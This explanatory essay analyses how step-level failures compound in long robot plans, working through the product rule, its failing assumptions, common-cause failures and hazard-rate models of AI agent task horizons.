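# How execution failures accumulate when robots carry out long plans

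## Robots, plans and the ways a physical step can fail

An embodied agent is a system, such as a warehouse arm or a humanoid that unloads a dishwasher, that senses its surroundings and acts on them through a body. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as a loop in which each action changes the world and therefore what the sensors pick up next. A slip early in a task can thus change what the robot faces for the rest of it.

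It is still unclear how long a task robots can manage alone. The AEI Team's *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) sets out six levels of autonomy, from a person steering every movement to a robot that works unaided in any environment. Robots that carry out several steps from a plain-language request, with a person on call to help, are at the fourth level. The survey found no evidence of sustained, unattended work at the fifth level across any broad domain.

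### A cup in a closed cupboard

Suppose someone asks a household robot to fetch a cup from a closed cupboard and set it on the table. A workable plan has five steps: go to the cupboard, open the door, grasp the cup, carry it to the table, and put it down. Each step runs one skill, a short behaviour with its own goal. The robot must open the door before it can grasp the cup, and every step has to succeed for the cup to end up on the table. In the simplest case, the plan's success rate is the product of the five steps' success rates, but real robots often violate the conditions this calculation assumes.

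Someone also has to decide what counts as success. Benchmarks do this with success conditions, which are statements about the world that must be true when the robot stops. BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of a thousand household activities, writes these in a formal language, with conditions such as the fridge being closed or the jar being inside the cabinet. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* that the scoring program looks only at the final state of the target objects. For the cup, the only condition might be that it stands on the table. If a second condition requires the cupboard door to be shut, a robot that left the door open no longer succeeds, although its motions are the same. Knocking over a vase on the way doesn't count against the robot in either case.

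A trial is one complete attempt at a task from a fresh starting state, which can differ between trials. The 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, a competition on 50 of the benchmark's tasks, gave each task ten trials and randomised the starting positions of the robot and the objects. A cup's handle might point towards the door in one trial and towards the wall in the next.

### From motor commands to a finished task

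A robot handling the cup operates on three time scales at once. A control step, which is one low-level command to the motors, recurs many times a second, a skill lasts seconds, and the whole task takes minutes. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the robot maker Figure, describes a humanoid's control system in which one part reasons slowly about goals, another sets target positions for the joints 200 times a second, and a third turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second. In the company's demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes with 61 actions, which is about four seconds and 4,000 motor commands per action.

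Counting failures per motor command would make little sense, because later commands in a good grasp correct the small errors of earlier ones. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multimodal Embodied Agents* that a click on a screen corresponds to a step of a robot's task, not to a single motor command. Figure's video shows one successful trial, and according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, the company gave neither error rates nor the number of attempts behind the footage.

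Two software designs are common. In one, a single policy handles the whole task. A policy is the program, usually a trained network, that turns observations into motor commands. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Rasouli and colleagues write it as a probability distribution, p(A | o), over short sequences of future actions A, given the current observation o (images, instruction, joint angles and hand position). The robot executes a sequence from that distribution, and the network computes again from a new observation. Such a system need not contain a list of steps, though someone watching a video of the robot can still divide the task into opening, grasping and carrying.

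In the other design, which keeps the list, a planner picks the next skill and a separate program executes it. The planner is now often a general-purpose model that takes in text and images. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's GPT Astra to a humanoid's library of skills, which included navigating, picking, placing and opening a drawer. In a kitchen new to the robot, the model chose each skill and its target, then received the result, so a failed grasp could change the next choice.

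Many systems combine the two. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), one policy writes the next subtask in words and another executes it. Figure objects to the older practice of using separate controllers for walking and grasping because of the transitions between them, which it considers slow and brittle. General models have also begun to replace the motor policy. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) removed that policy and let GPT-6 Astra select motion targets directly, while *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) tests the same model both in direct control and as a planner that calls a trained policy. In *VIA* (2026), where coding agents steer robots through a visual interface, success rose from 38% to 73% to 100% with successively stronger OpenAI models.

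### Why the same command ends differently

The command to close the gripper at a certain point can have different results, whichever design issues it, partly because the robot's measurements are imperfect. Cameras, joint encoders and touch sensors run at different rates, with different noise and delay, so the robot's estimate of where the cup's handle is will be slightly wrong and out of date. An image can also show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain, as Gao and colleagues note. For example, a half-full cup seen from below the shelf looks much like an empty one but behaves differently in the gripper.

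Contact adds more variation. Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, analysed runs in which a robot arm gave an object 2,000 identical pushes on each of four surfaces. Each push had the same contact point and direction relative to the object and, in the run that the paper illustrates, covered 150 millimetres at 20 millimetres a second. The object still ended up in widely different places, on some surfaces in separate clusters. Ma and Rodriguez traced most of the spread to the object's starting angle. This angle varied because the arm dragged the object back to roughly the middle of the surface after every push, and it mattered because the surfaces resisted sliding more in some directions than in others. When plotted against the starting angle, the outcomes looked almost deterministic. Wear probably accounts for much of the remaining scatter on two of the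 plastics.

"Chance" in a robot's success rate often means detail that nobody measured. Ma and Rodriguez call the variability "explainable but inevitable in practice", which seems right. If a cupboard hinge sticks in damp weather, a robot without a sensor for this will open the door only some of the time, even though each failure has a physical cause. A hidden cause like this can also persist from one attempt to the next, whereas each coin toss is independent of the last.

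The arm is also imprecise. *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026) reports that a low-cost robot failed some grasps even though the policy had located the object and started the right motion, and it attributes these failures to the hardware's limited precision. Delay adds to the problem because the scene can change while the computer works, so a target that was geometrically correct can be out of date before the arm acts on it. If a child slides the cup along the shelf in that interval, the command sends the arm to the cup's old position.

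The policy itself also adds randomness. Many current policies start with a vector of random numbers and refine it over several passes into a motion, using methods called diffusion and flow matching. Different random numbers can produce different motions from the same image. In one set of experiments with π0, a widely used VLA, the vector held 1,600 numbers, 32 for each of 50 future actions.

Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, showed how much success can depend on that draw. With fresh random numbers each time, a real robot arm picked up a block in 80% of attempts. The researchers then froze the starting vector. They tried six candidates for 25 attempts each and tested the best on 50 new attempts, where it succeeded 98% of the time. Another vector from the same search succeeded twice in 50 attempts. The network's weights never changed. The draw can evidently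 determine whether the robot uses a good way of doing the task or a bad one, and engineers can hold it fixed, unlike friction.

Simulation does not remove the variation either. Rasouli and colleagues re-ran the winning entry of the BEHAVIOR challenge with its published weights and random seeds, and on three tasks the scores differed from the official ones by more than 27%. They suspect the gap came from small differences between runs in lighting, shadows and the look of objects.

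### Execution failure and planning failure

A robot can fail a trial even when it performs every motion perfectly. For example, it might choose the wrong step and bring a bowl instead of the cup. *Guardian* (2025) defines a planning error as an incorrect division of the task into parts, and an execution error as a part that the robot does not complete. In terms of steps, a planning failure occurs when the robot chooses the wrong step, and an execution failure occurs when it chooses a suitable step but doesn't carry it out successfully.

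*FIT-MAC* (2026) describes two trials that failed in different ways. In one, the instruction named the bowl next to a cookie box, but the system chose and grasped the bowl next to a ramekin. In the other, the system identified the right bowl, but the gripper repeatedly failed to grasp it until the task stalled.

Planning also includes the order of steps. Rasouli and colleagues often saw a robot pick up an object in each hand before turning to the cabinet it had to open. Both grasps succeeded, but the plan failed because the robot had no free hand for the door. Whether a step is sound also depends on what the rest of the robot's body can do. Figure's humanoid, with its hands full, closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot.

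Some wrong choices begin with errors in perception. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) had Claude models control a simulated robot and found that the models often misread their surroundings. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, while in written versions of the same everyday situations the models behaved safely nearly every time. A planner that chooses well from a written description can therefore still choose badly when it relies on a camera. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the count doesn't indicate how often such failures would happen in real homes.

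At present execution seems to be the larger problem. Rasouli and colleagues had eight robotics experts review 500 recordings and sort the errors into ten types. Failed grasps occurred in more tasks than any other type. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tested policies on a low-cost arm and found high rates of execution failure for all of them, including π0.5, which was best at interpreting the tasks. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) reports that general models outperform specialised VLAs but still have bottlenecks in physical execution.

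These tallies deserve some suspicion, though. Most of the failed grasps in BEHAVIOR involved objects without a clear place to take hold, such as a book lying flat on a table. The robot needed to push the book to the table's edge first, so the failure could reasonably be labelled a bad grasp or a missing step. Definitions also differ between papers. *Spa-Bench* (2026) counts a grasp failure when the policy selects the right target but does not get or keep a usable hold before transport, whereas *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations* includes objects that slip or drop later in the execution. A cup that falls halfway to the table would therefore count as a grasp failure only in the second paper.

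The labels rest on little evidence. Gao and colleagues insist that a missed grasp is an outcome that does not reveal its cause. The position estimate may have been stale, the grip unsuitable or the command late. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about an object that lands outside its target area, which could result from a misread instruction, an unsuitable plan or clumsy handling.

### What software agents have and robots lack

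Software agents also fail, but they have ways to check and undo their steps that robots lack. An agent copying a file from one folder to another, for example, can list the folder to see exactly what is there. The copy command returns a code that indicates whether it succeeded. If the file went to the wrong place, the agent can delete the copy and start again.

The cupboard has no such listing, so the robot has to infer the cup's position from images, which don't show the far side of the cup or, until the door opens, anything inside the cupboard. Simulated benchmarks make this difference a little harder to see, because the scoring program reads the exact state of each object while the policy receives only images and joint readings.

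A robot also gets no automatic signal that a grasp has worked, since a closed gripper may hold a cup or nothing. In one trial in *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), the robot missed a black bowl and carried its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. An open-loop plan is a fixed sequence of steps that a robot carries out without checking whether each one worked, and at the level of steps this describes the robot's behaviour well. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes today's VLAs as entirely open-loop, which goes too far, since they take in new images as they run. Engineers can add a verifier, a component that uses sensor data to assess whether a step succeeded, but it will make mistakes too. In a trial from *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026), the component that tracks progress was late to detect that the bread was already in place, which delayed the next step.

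Being unable to undo actions may do the most harm on long tasks. Chen and colleagues note that digital actions are not always reversible, but an agent on a screen can often return to an earlier page and try again from the same state. A robot has to try again from whatever state its mistake produced. A gripper that nudges a cup as it misses may leave it at the back of the shelf, out of reach, or at the front, half over the edge. If the cup falls and breaks, the robot cannot recover by trying again.

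## Multiplying step success rates

In the cup example, suppose the robot gets one attempt at each step and can't go back. It reaches the cupboard in 99% of attempts, opens the door in 90%, grasps the cup in 85%, carries it safely in 98% and sets it down properly in 97%. Out of 1,000 trials, about 990 reach the cupboard, 891 get the door open, 757 grasp the cup, 742 reach the table and 720 finish. The plan therefore succeeds 72% of the time, which is lower than the 85% success rate of grasping, the least reliable step.

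Each of those counts is the one before it multiplied by a step success probability. For a plan of n steps, this gives the product rule:

P(plan succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ

If every step has the same p, the right-hand side is pⁿ.

The derivation starts from the identity that the chance of all the steps succeeding equals the chance that step 1 succeeds, times the chance that step 2 succeeds given that step 1 did, and so on to the end. Each factor is a conditional step success, the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. Wang (2026) writes task success in this form in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* and notes that it "requires no independence assumption". The identity predicts very little, because the conditional rates have to come from trials of the plan itself. But if failures are independent, earlier successes make no difference to a later step,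 so its conditional rate equals its ordinary rate p, which an engineer can measure by testing the skill alone. Most of the problems with multiplying step success rates come from substituting p for the conditional rates.

Reliability engineers know the rule as Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a German aircraft engineer who helped design the V-1 flying bomb in the Second World War. It applies to components in series, where the system works only if every component works. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, recount that the first ten V-1s all failed despite their high-quality parts, and that Lusser quickly derived the law when he analysed the missile. They describe him as a mathematician and outside consultant, although he had helped design the missile, so the story may have been embellished. *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* dates his view of reliability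 as a separate discipline to 1941.

Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, presented the same arithmetic to American engineers. A missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, works 60% of the time, and one with 300 such components works 5% of the time. The rule suits missiles better than robots because a missile's components are separate pieces of hardware, while a robot uses the same arm, cameras and policy for successive steps, and each step starts from the state the previous one left.

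### How quickly the product falls

The table gives pⁿ for four step success probabilities.

| Step success probability | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59.0% | 34.9% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 77.4% | 59.9% | 35.8% | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |

A skill that works 90% of the time looks good in a demonstration, but a plan with twenty such steps fails about 88% of the time.

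The per-step success rate p needed to reach a target over n steps is the nth root of the target. A 90% chance of completing all 20 steps of a plan requires p = 0.9^(1/20), or about 0.9947, which allows one failure in roughly 190 step attempts. Raising the target to 99% allows only one in about 2,000.

The same equation gives the longest plan that a robot can complete at a target success rate T. Setting pⁿ = T and solving for n gives n = ln T / ln p. If the failure rate per step, q = 1 − p, is small, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so n is approximately −ln T / q, and halving q roughly doubles n. With a target of 50%, a failure rate of 2% per step allows 34 steps, 1% allows 68 and 0.5% allows 138. The improvement from 99% to 99.5% success per step therefore doubles the plan length, though it would barely show on a chart of single-skill results. Halving the failure rate has a larger proportional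 effect when failures are common, but the plans remain short. Going from 40% to 20% multiplies the length by about 2.3, from 1.4 steps to 3.1.

Another way to express the same thing is the average number of steps that a robot completes before its first failure. Imagine a plan with no end. The robot completes at least one step with probability p, at least two with probability p², and at least k with probability pᵏ. The average of a count like this equals the sum of those probabilities, because a run of three completed steps adds one to each of the first three terms. The average is therefore

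p + p² + p³ + ... = p / (1 − p)

which is 9 steps for p = 0.9, 19 for p = 0.95 and 99 for p = 0.99. If the plan stops after n steps, the sum stops at pⁿ and comes to p(1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p). For five steps at p = 0.9, that is about 3.7.

The average number of steps a robot completes before failing is higher than the number it completes in a typical run, because a few very long runs pull the average up. A robot with a per-step success rate of p = 0.95 completes 19 steps on average, but it finishes a 19-step plan only 38% of the time, and more than half of its runs fail within 14 steps.

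Some experiments on real robots record this count. *Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports 20 trials per task, in which the robot could attempt a stage only after completing all the earlier ones. Each trial was scored by the number of stages completed before the first failure, and the paper gives the share of trials that completed each stage. For a task with a fixed number of stages, the sum of those shares is the average number completed. Dividing each share by the previous one gives the conditional step success of that stage.

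The later stages get fewer tests, however. If p = 0.9 at every step, only 23% of trials reach the fifteenth. Wang encountered this problem when coding agents rewrote a simulated robot's skills over 123 rounds. The robot's main task, putting condiments on the top shelf of a fridge, took about fifteen steps, and attempts usually failed early. Almost all the changes that passed the tests were to perception, the first stage of each task, and the robot never completed the fridge task.

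### Four premises

Written out as an argument, the product rule looks like this:

Premise 1: Every step is necessary.

Premise 2: A step has the same success probability wherever it occurs.

Premise 3: Failures are independent.

Premise 4: Nothing is repaired.

Conclusion: The plan's success rate is the product of the success rates that its steps have when tested alone.

Every step is necessary when the cup is in a closed cupboard. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) assumes that every step is necessary in its method for choosing sequences of skills, so a single failed skill means a failed plan. But if the cupboard is already open, the robot can fail at the door-opening step and still fetch the cup. Carhart's example of an unnecessary part is a missile's spare guidance system. If each system fails a quarter of the time and the second can take over from the first,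 the missile is lost only when both fail, so reliability rises from 75% to 94%. Carhart adds that the device that switches between them has to be reliable too. Steps that the success conditions don't include, such as closing the cupboard afterwards, add no factor to the product.

Whether p stays the same depends on the state in which a step begins. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz, 2026) tests a simulated arm that reaches for a cube, grasps it and lifts it, with a separately trained skill for each part. Success rates of 0.956, 0.912 and 0.985 multiply to about 0.86, and each skill's rate in the sequence was within 0.03 of its rate alone. Even if all three differences went the same way, a prediction from the separate tests would be off by only about eight percentage points. The rates probably agree partly because each later skill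 was trained from states where the previous one had succeeded.

Multiplying step success rates assumes that completing one step doesn't change the next step's chance of success. This assumption failed in *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* (2026), which ran the policy π0.5 on 64 ordered pairs of simulated tabletop skills, ten times each. Success dropped from 98.0% to 14.2% when the second skill began directly where the first had ended. The first skill had changed the arm's pose, the camera's view and the scene. Moving the arm back to its usual starting pose between the two skills raised success to 82.8%, so most of the loss came from the arm's position.

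Failures at different steps are plausibly independent when their causes don't carry over from one step to the next. If a policy draws new random numbers before each motion, for example, a bad draw at the cupboard doesn't affect the draw at the table. But wear persists from one step to the next. *Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations* (2026) describes a robot that builds with toy bricks and records how often each transition between skills fails. The researchers treat a high failure rate as a sign that a brick is worn, and suggest that the planner pick another. A worn brick can spoil both the grasp and the placement, so these two failures tend to occur together.

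*Remember What Changes the Odds* (2026) uses the product rule to derive an upper limit on the success rate of a robot that never notices, and so never repairs, its mistakes. In the paper's simplified model, a robot visits a series of stations and must choose between two ways of doing the job at each one. One of them is right 70% of the time. A robot that ignores its failures therefore can't succeed more than 70% of the time at each station, or 17% of the time over all five stations in a five-station plan, and slips reduce these rates further.

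Many robots retry failed actions. The robot in *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) follows a behaviour tree, a branching chart of actions and checks, and gets up to three attempts at an action. The rule is still useful if p is the chance that an action succeeds within those attempts. Because the tree lists every action, engineers can calculate the product before the robot moves and assign an action with a low success rate to a staff member.

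Multiplying step success rates also relies on the assumption, seldom stated, that finished work stays finished. A robot might put a cup on the table and then knock it off while reaching for a plate. Both steps succeeded when they happened, but the final state is wrong.

### A test with one to ten placements

*LADDER* (2026) comes close to testing the rule directly. Its simulated tabletop tasks require one to ten placements, where a placement means picking up one object and putting it somewhere. Objects stay the same size in the longer tasks, so size doesn't make them harder to grasp.

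Two of the systems behave very differently on the largest of its three suites. One, which I'll call timed switching, gives a trained policy one placement at a time and moves on after 5.4 seconds whether or not the placement worked. The other, GPT-Policy, has GPT-6 Astra choose one movement at a time and look at a new image before choosing the next.

| Placements | Timed switching, observed | 0.917ⁿ | GPT-Policy, observed | 0.90ⁿ |
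|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 91.7% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 56.2% | 84.1% | 87.0% | 81.0% |
| 3 | 29.6% | 77.1% | 75.0% | 72.9% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 70.7% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 64.8% | 48.8% | 59.0% |
| 7 | 0.0% | 54.5% | 47.5% | 47.8% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 42.0% | 35.4% | 34.9% |

With timed switching, the rule is far too optimistic. Chance in the 48 single-placement trials can't explain the gap, since even a true rate of 80% would predict 33% for five placements. Much of the early shortfall probably comes from the time allowed for each placement. The system stays on its last placement until the time budget runs out, so a lone placement gets up to 20 seconds, while every placement before the last gets 5.4 seconds. The researchers chose that interval because it was the median time for a completed placement when the system could check the simulator's exact state, so about half of such placements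 take longer. The 91.7% success rate therefore applies only to a last placement.

The two-placement result implies a success rate of about 61% for a placement that isn't last. The product rule then predicts 34% for three placements, fairly near the observed 29.6%, but 21% for four, well above the observed 4.8%. The longer tasks must therefore have other causes of failure. Some require the robot to move the same object more than once, and the arm sometimes knocks an object it has already placed out of position. Software agents can also do worse than the rule predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B completed 22.2% of long tasks, compared with the 33.0% predicted from its results on short ones.

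GPT-Policy's success rate stays within about ten percentage points of 0.90ⁿ at every length from two to ten placements. The value 0.90 was fitted to the longer tasks, so this match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, but 0.90 is compatible with the 41 successes in 48 single-placement trials. The close fit is a little surprising because GPT-Policy can correct its mistakes, but most corrections probably happen within a placement. Multiplying success rates can then work well if each step is a whole placement, including corrections, even though it would fail for the separate movements.

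### What counts as one step

The rule depends on the number of steps, but the same physical task can be divided into steps in different ways. Suppose that taking the cup from the shelf is one skill that succeeds with probability 0.9. An engineer could equally list six sub-steps: raise the hand, line it up with the handle, move it forward, close the fingers, lift, and draw back. If each of these succeeds with probability 0.983, the six together succeed about 90% of the time, and the prediction for the whole plan is unchanged. Counting six steps but keeping 0.9 for each would wrongly give 53%.

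Dividing a step into smaller ones doesn't change the plan's overall success rate. The logarithm of that rate is the sum of the logarithms of the steps' success rates, and dividing a step splits its logarithm into smaller parts with the same total. When failures are rare, the sum is roughly the total of the failure rates, apart from its sign. Carhart worked through the example of a missile that is allowed to fail 5% of the time. Engineers can allow each component a 1% failure rate if they divide the missile into five components, but only 0.1% if they divide it into 50.

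The number of steps in a plan therefore doesn't determine how often it succeeds unless p is also known. The German V-2 rocket had about 30,000 parts and, by Carhart's account, worked at least 75% of the time in combat. If all those parts were in series and equally reliable, each would have failed at most about once in 100,000 flights. A household robot with a five-step plan and p = 0.9 would succeed about 59% of the time, less often than the rocket.

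Robotics papers divide tasks in equally different ways. Nouri and colleagues count reaching, grasping and lifting as three skills, while *LADDER* counts all three and the placement that follows as one subgoal. Wang's fridge task has about fifteen steps, but *LADDER* would count it as two subgoals, plus one for each item the robot has to move off the top shelf. A robot that completes fifteen-step tasks in one paper may therefore be doing less than a robot that completes four-step tasks in another.

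Dividing a plan into finer steps also makes the assumptions behind the multiplication less likely to hold. Lining up the hand and closing the fingers both depend on the same estimate of where the handle is, so their failures are unlikely to be independent, and the second movement may correct a small error in the first. It makes more sense to end each step at a state that someone can check, such as an open door or a cup held clear of the shelf. Engineers can then measure p for each step and compare the product of these values with the results of complete trials.

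## When failures are not independent

Even when failures are not independent, a plan's success rate equals the product c₁ × c₂ × ... × cₙ, where cᵢ is the probability that step i succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. An average success rate from separate tests can be a poor estimate of these probabilities, because it can hide large differences between the places where the robot works.

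### Easy homes and hard homes

Suppose a robot carries out ten-step plans in many homes. In half of them, the light is good and the cupboards are tidy, and each step succeeds with probability 0.99. In the other half, each step succeeds with probability 0.81. Within any one home, failures are independent. An engineer who tests single steps in randomly chosen homes will measure a success rate of 0.90, and the product rule then predicts 0.90¹⁰, or 35%, for the whole plan. But the plan succeeds 90% of the time in an easy home (0.99¹⁰) and 12% of the time in a hard one (0.81¹⁰), so the true average is about 51%, although no individual home has a success rate near that.

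The product rule can only err on the low side here, provided that each home has a single p for all its steps. With two steps, the average of p² exceeds the square of the average p by exactly the variance of p, which can't be negative. For longer plans, the argument relies on the shape of the curve pⁿ. It bends upwards, so it never drops below the straight line that touches it at the average value, m:

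pⁿ ≥ mⁿ + n mⁿ⁻¹ (p − m)

Averaging both sides over all homes removes the last term, because p − m averages to zero. The average of pⁿ is therefore at least mⁿ, and for plans of two or more steps the two are equal only if every home has the same p. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The average of pⁿ is also at most m, because pⁿ is never larger than p. An average step success rate of 0.90 can therefore give any ten-step success rate from 35% to 90%. The robot would reach 90% if it never failed in nine homes out of ten and always failed in the tenth.

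Multiplying the average success rates of the steps can overestimate a plan's success if the homes that make one step easy make another hard. Suppose that in half the homes the cupboard door opens 99% of the time and the grasp works 81% of the time, and in the other half the figures are swapped. Both steps average 90%, so the product rule predicts 81% for the pair, but the actual rate in every home is about 80%. Dim light or clutter usually makes several steps harder at once, though, so when homes differ, the product rule is more likely to underestimate success.

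The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. At step k of a plan, it is 1 − cₖ. In the example, it falls as the plan goes on, even though it is constant within each home. The table covers 1,000 trials, 500 of them in easy homes.

| Step | Trials that reach it | Share in easy homes | Hazard at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 900 | 55% | 9.1% |
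| 4 | 751 | 65% | 7.4% |
| 6 | 650 | 73% | 5.8% |
| 8 | 580 | 80% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 532 | 86% | 3.5% |

By step 10, most of the trials in hard homes have failed, so the remaining ones are mostly in easy homes. The robot itself hasn't become any better at its job.

Repeating trials in the same setting can expose such differences. If the robot attempts the plan twice in each home, it succeeds both times in about 42% of them, compared with 26% if all homes were alike. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) reports trials in which a robot handled an energy bar twice from each of ten starting conditions. One policy failed both trials from three of the conditions and succeeded in all the others. Six failures scattered at random among the 20 trials would form three complete pairs only about once in 320 times. Clustering like this also makes 20 trials less informative than 20 independent ones.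 The other policy's seven failures were more spread out, with two from each of two conditions and one from each of three others.

Software agents show the same pattern. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, which measures what AI agents can do, reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

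### Common causes in robots

Reliability engineers use the term common-cause failure for several failures that share a cause. Robots are prone to these because every step uses the same cameras, arm and gripper. If a camera is miscalibrated, so that its real position differs from the one stored in the software, the robot may misjudge the location of every object by a centimetre or two, which makes every grasp and placement less reliable. A worn gripper pad can let smooth objects slip throughout the plan.

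Suppose a robot's camera is miscalibrated on one day in ten. On those days each step succeeds half the time, and on the others 99% of the time. The average step success rate is 0.941, which would give a ten-step plan a 54% chance of success if failures were independent. The actual rate is 81%, because the failures are concentrated on the bad days, when only about one plan in a thousand succeeds. Halving the step failure rate on good days would raise the overall figure from 81% to about 86%, while keeping the camera calibrated would raise it to 90%. Records of which failures occurred on the same day would therefore help more than a single average.

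For a given average step success rate, clustered failures spoil fewer of the plans in which every step must work, but they make backup parts less useful. In Carhart's missile, a spare guidance system raised reliability from 75% to 94%, assuming the two systems failed independently. If the same cause always disabled both, reliability would stay at 75%. A second camera of the same model on the same loose bracket is a weak backup because it can fail for the same reasons as the first.

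One perception error can also cause several steps to fail within a trial. A robot that hasn't located a cup can't grasp it, carry it or set it down. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) examined 231 failed trials of a simulated robot and found that perception was one of the two largest sources of failure. In many of the perception failures, the robot never located its target.

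A shared cause can also arise partway through a trial. If someone bumps the camera after the fourth step, for example, the hazard rises for the remaining steps. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) studies a related problem by changing the simulated world while a policy is working. The VLA π0.5 succeeded in 80.0% of ordinary trials and 67.2% of changed ones when it observed the scene every eight actions. When it observed every two actions, the gap was still 13 percentage points, so infrequent observations alone don't explain the loss. Measured hazard can fall because the hard cases fail early and drop out, or rise because something goes wrong partway through, and both can happen in the same set of trials.

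### A half-life for software agents

The simplest model of failure over time ignores this variation and assumes a constant hazard. The philosopher Toby Ord applied it to software agents in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He used data from METR, which had timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and estimated each AI model's 50% horizon. This is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

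If an agent has a constant hazard of λ per minute of human working time, its chance of completing a task of t minutes is

S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ = ln 2 / λ. The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. The formula is the product rule with minutes in place of steps, so doubling a task's length squares the success rate. It also fixes the ratio between horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon must be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the 50% horizon, which is about a third. The 99% horizon must be about a seventieth.

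Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, about a quarter as long, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the 80% horizon at roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon across models. For a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon at 12 hours, and the 80% horizon was about an hour and ten minutes, a tenth as long.

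These ratios depend heavily on a few failures at easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the fitted 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to more than two hours. The 50% horizon fell even though the model did strictly better in the altered data, because removing the failures on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

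Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls over time if κ is lower and rises if it is higher. Every AI model had a κ below 1, with the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans had the lowest value, 0.37. This persuaded Ord to abandon the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). With a κ of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon, which is closer to the later measurements than the one third predicted by a constant hazard. The data provide little evidence about very high reliability. Ord points out that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit about equally well, but the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long.

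A falling hazard curve alone doesn't show that an agent becomes safer as it works. METR's tasks differ in difficulty as well as length, and Hamilton warns that the data can't separate the two. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a falling curve for the same reason that the mixture of homes did. Ord's original essay raised this possibility for the human results, since the participants differed in ability. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a Weibull curve with κ below 1 can result from tasks whose hazards are constant but differ from one another, and even from tasks in which the hazard rises.

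Zhao also tested whether early steps are equally hard in short and long tasks. The language model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of small calculations, each using the previous answer. The 24-step tasks were the first halves of the 48-step ones. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs, but in only 573 of 800 long ones. In follow-up experiments, most of this model's drop in accuracy came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A robot could face a similar problem, because a table with ten objects to put away is more crowded at the first grasp than a table with one.

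The hazard seems to have risen during Zhao's long runs. If it had stayed level or fallen in every problem, the share of runs with all 48 steps right would have been at least as high as the chance that two separate runs both got the first 24 right. The actual share was about 50 percentage points lower. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, also reports a rising hazard for nine language models on synthetic tasks. A constant-hazard curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, yet average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. This drop is weaker evidence of a rising hazard than it appears, because the models rarely recovered from a mistake. The last third therefore includes many steps already spoiled by an earlier error, whereas a hazard rate is calculated only from runs that have not yet failed.

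No one appears to have published a comparable fit for robots that handle objects. The nearest physical case is driving, in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR took the average distance that Tesla's self-driving software covered between disengagements (when a person takes over from the software), converted it to time and multiplied by ln 2. That calculation assumes a constant hazard, so it can't test for one. The paper also includes RLBench, a simulated robot benchmark, but METR says it would still like to have success rates for the individual RLBench tasks.

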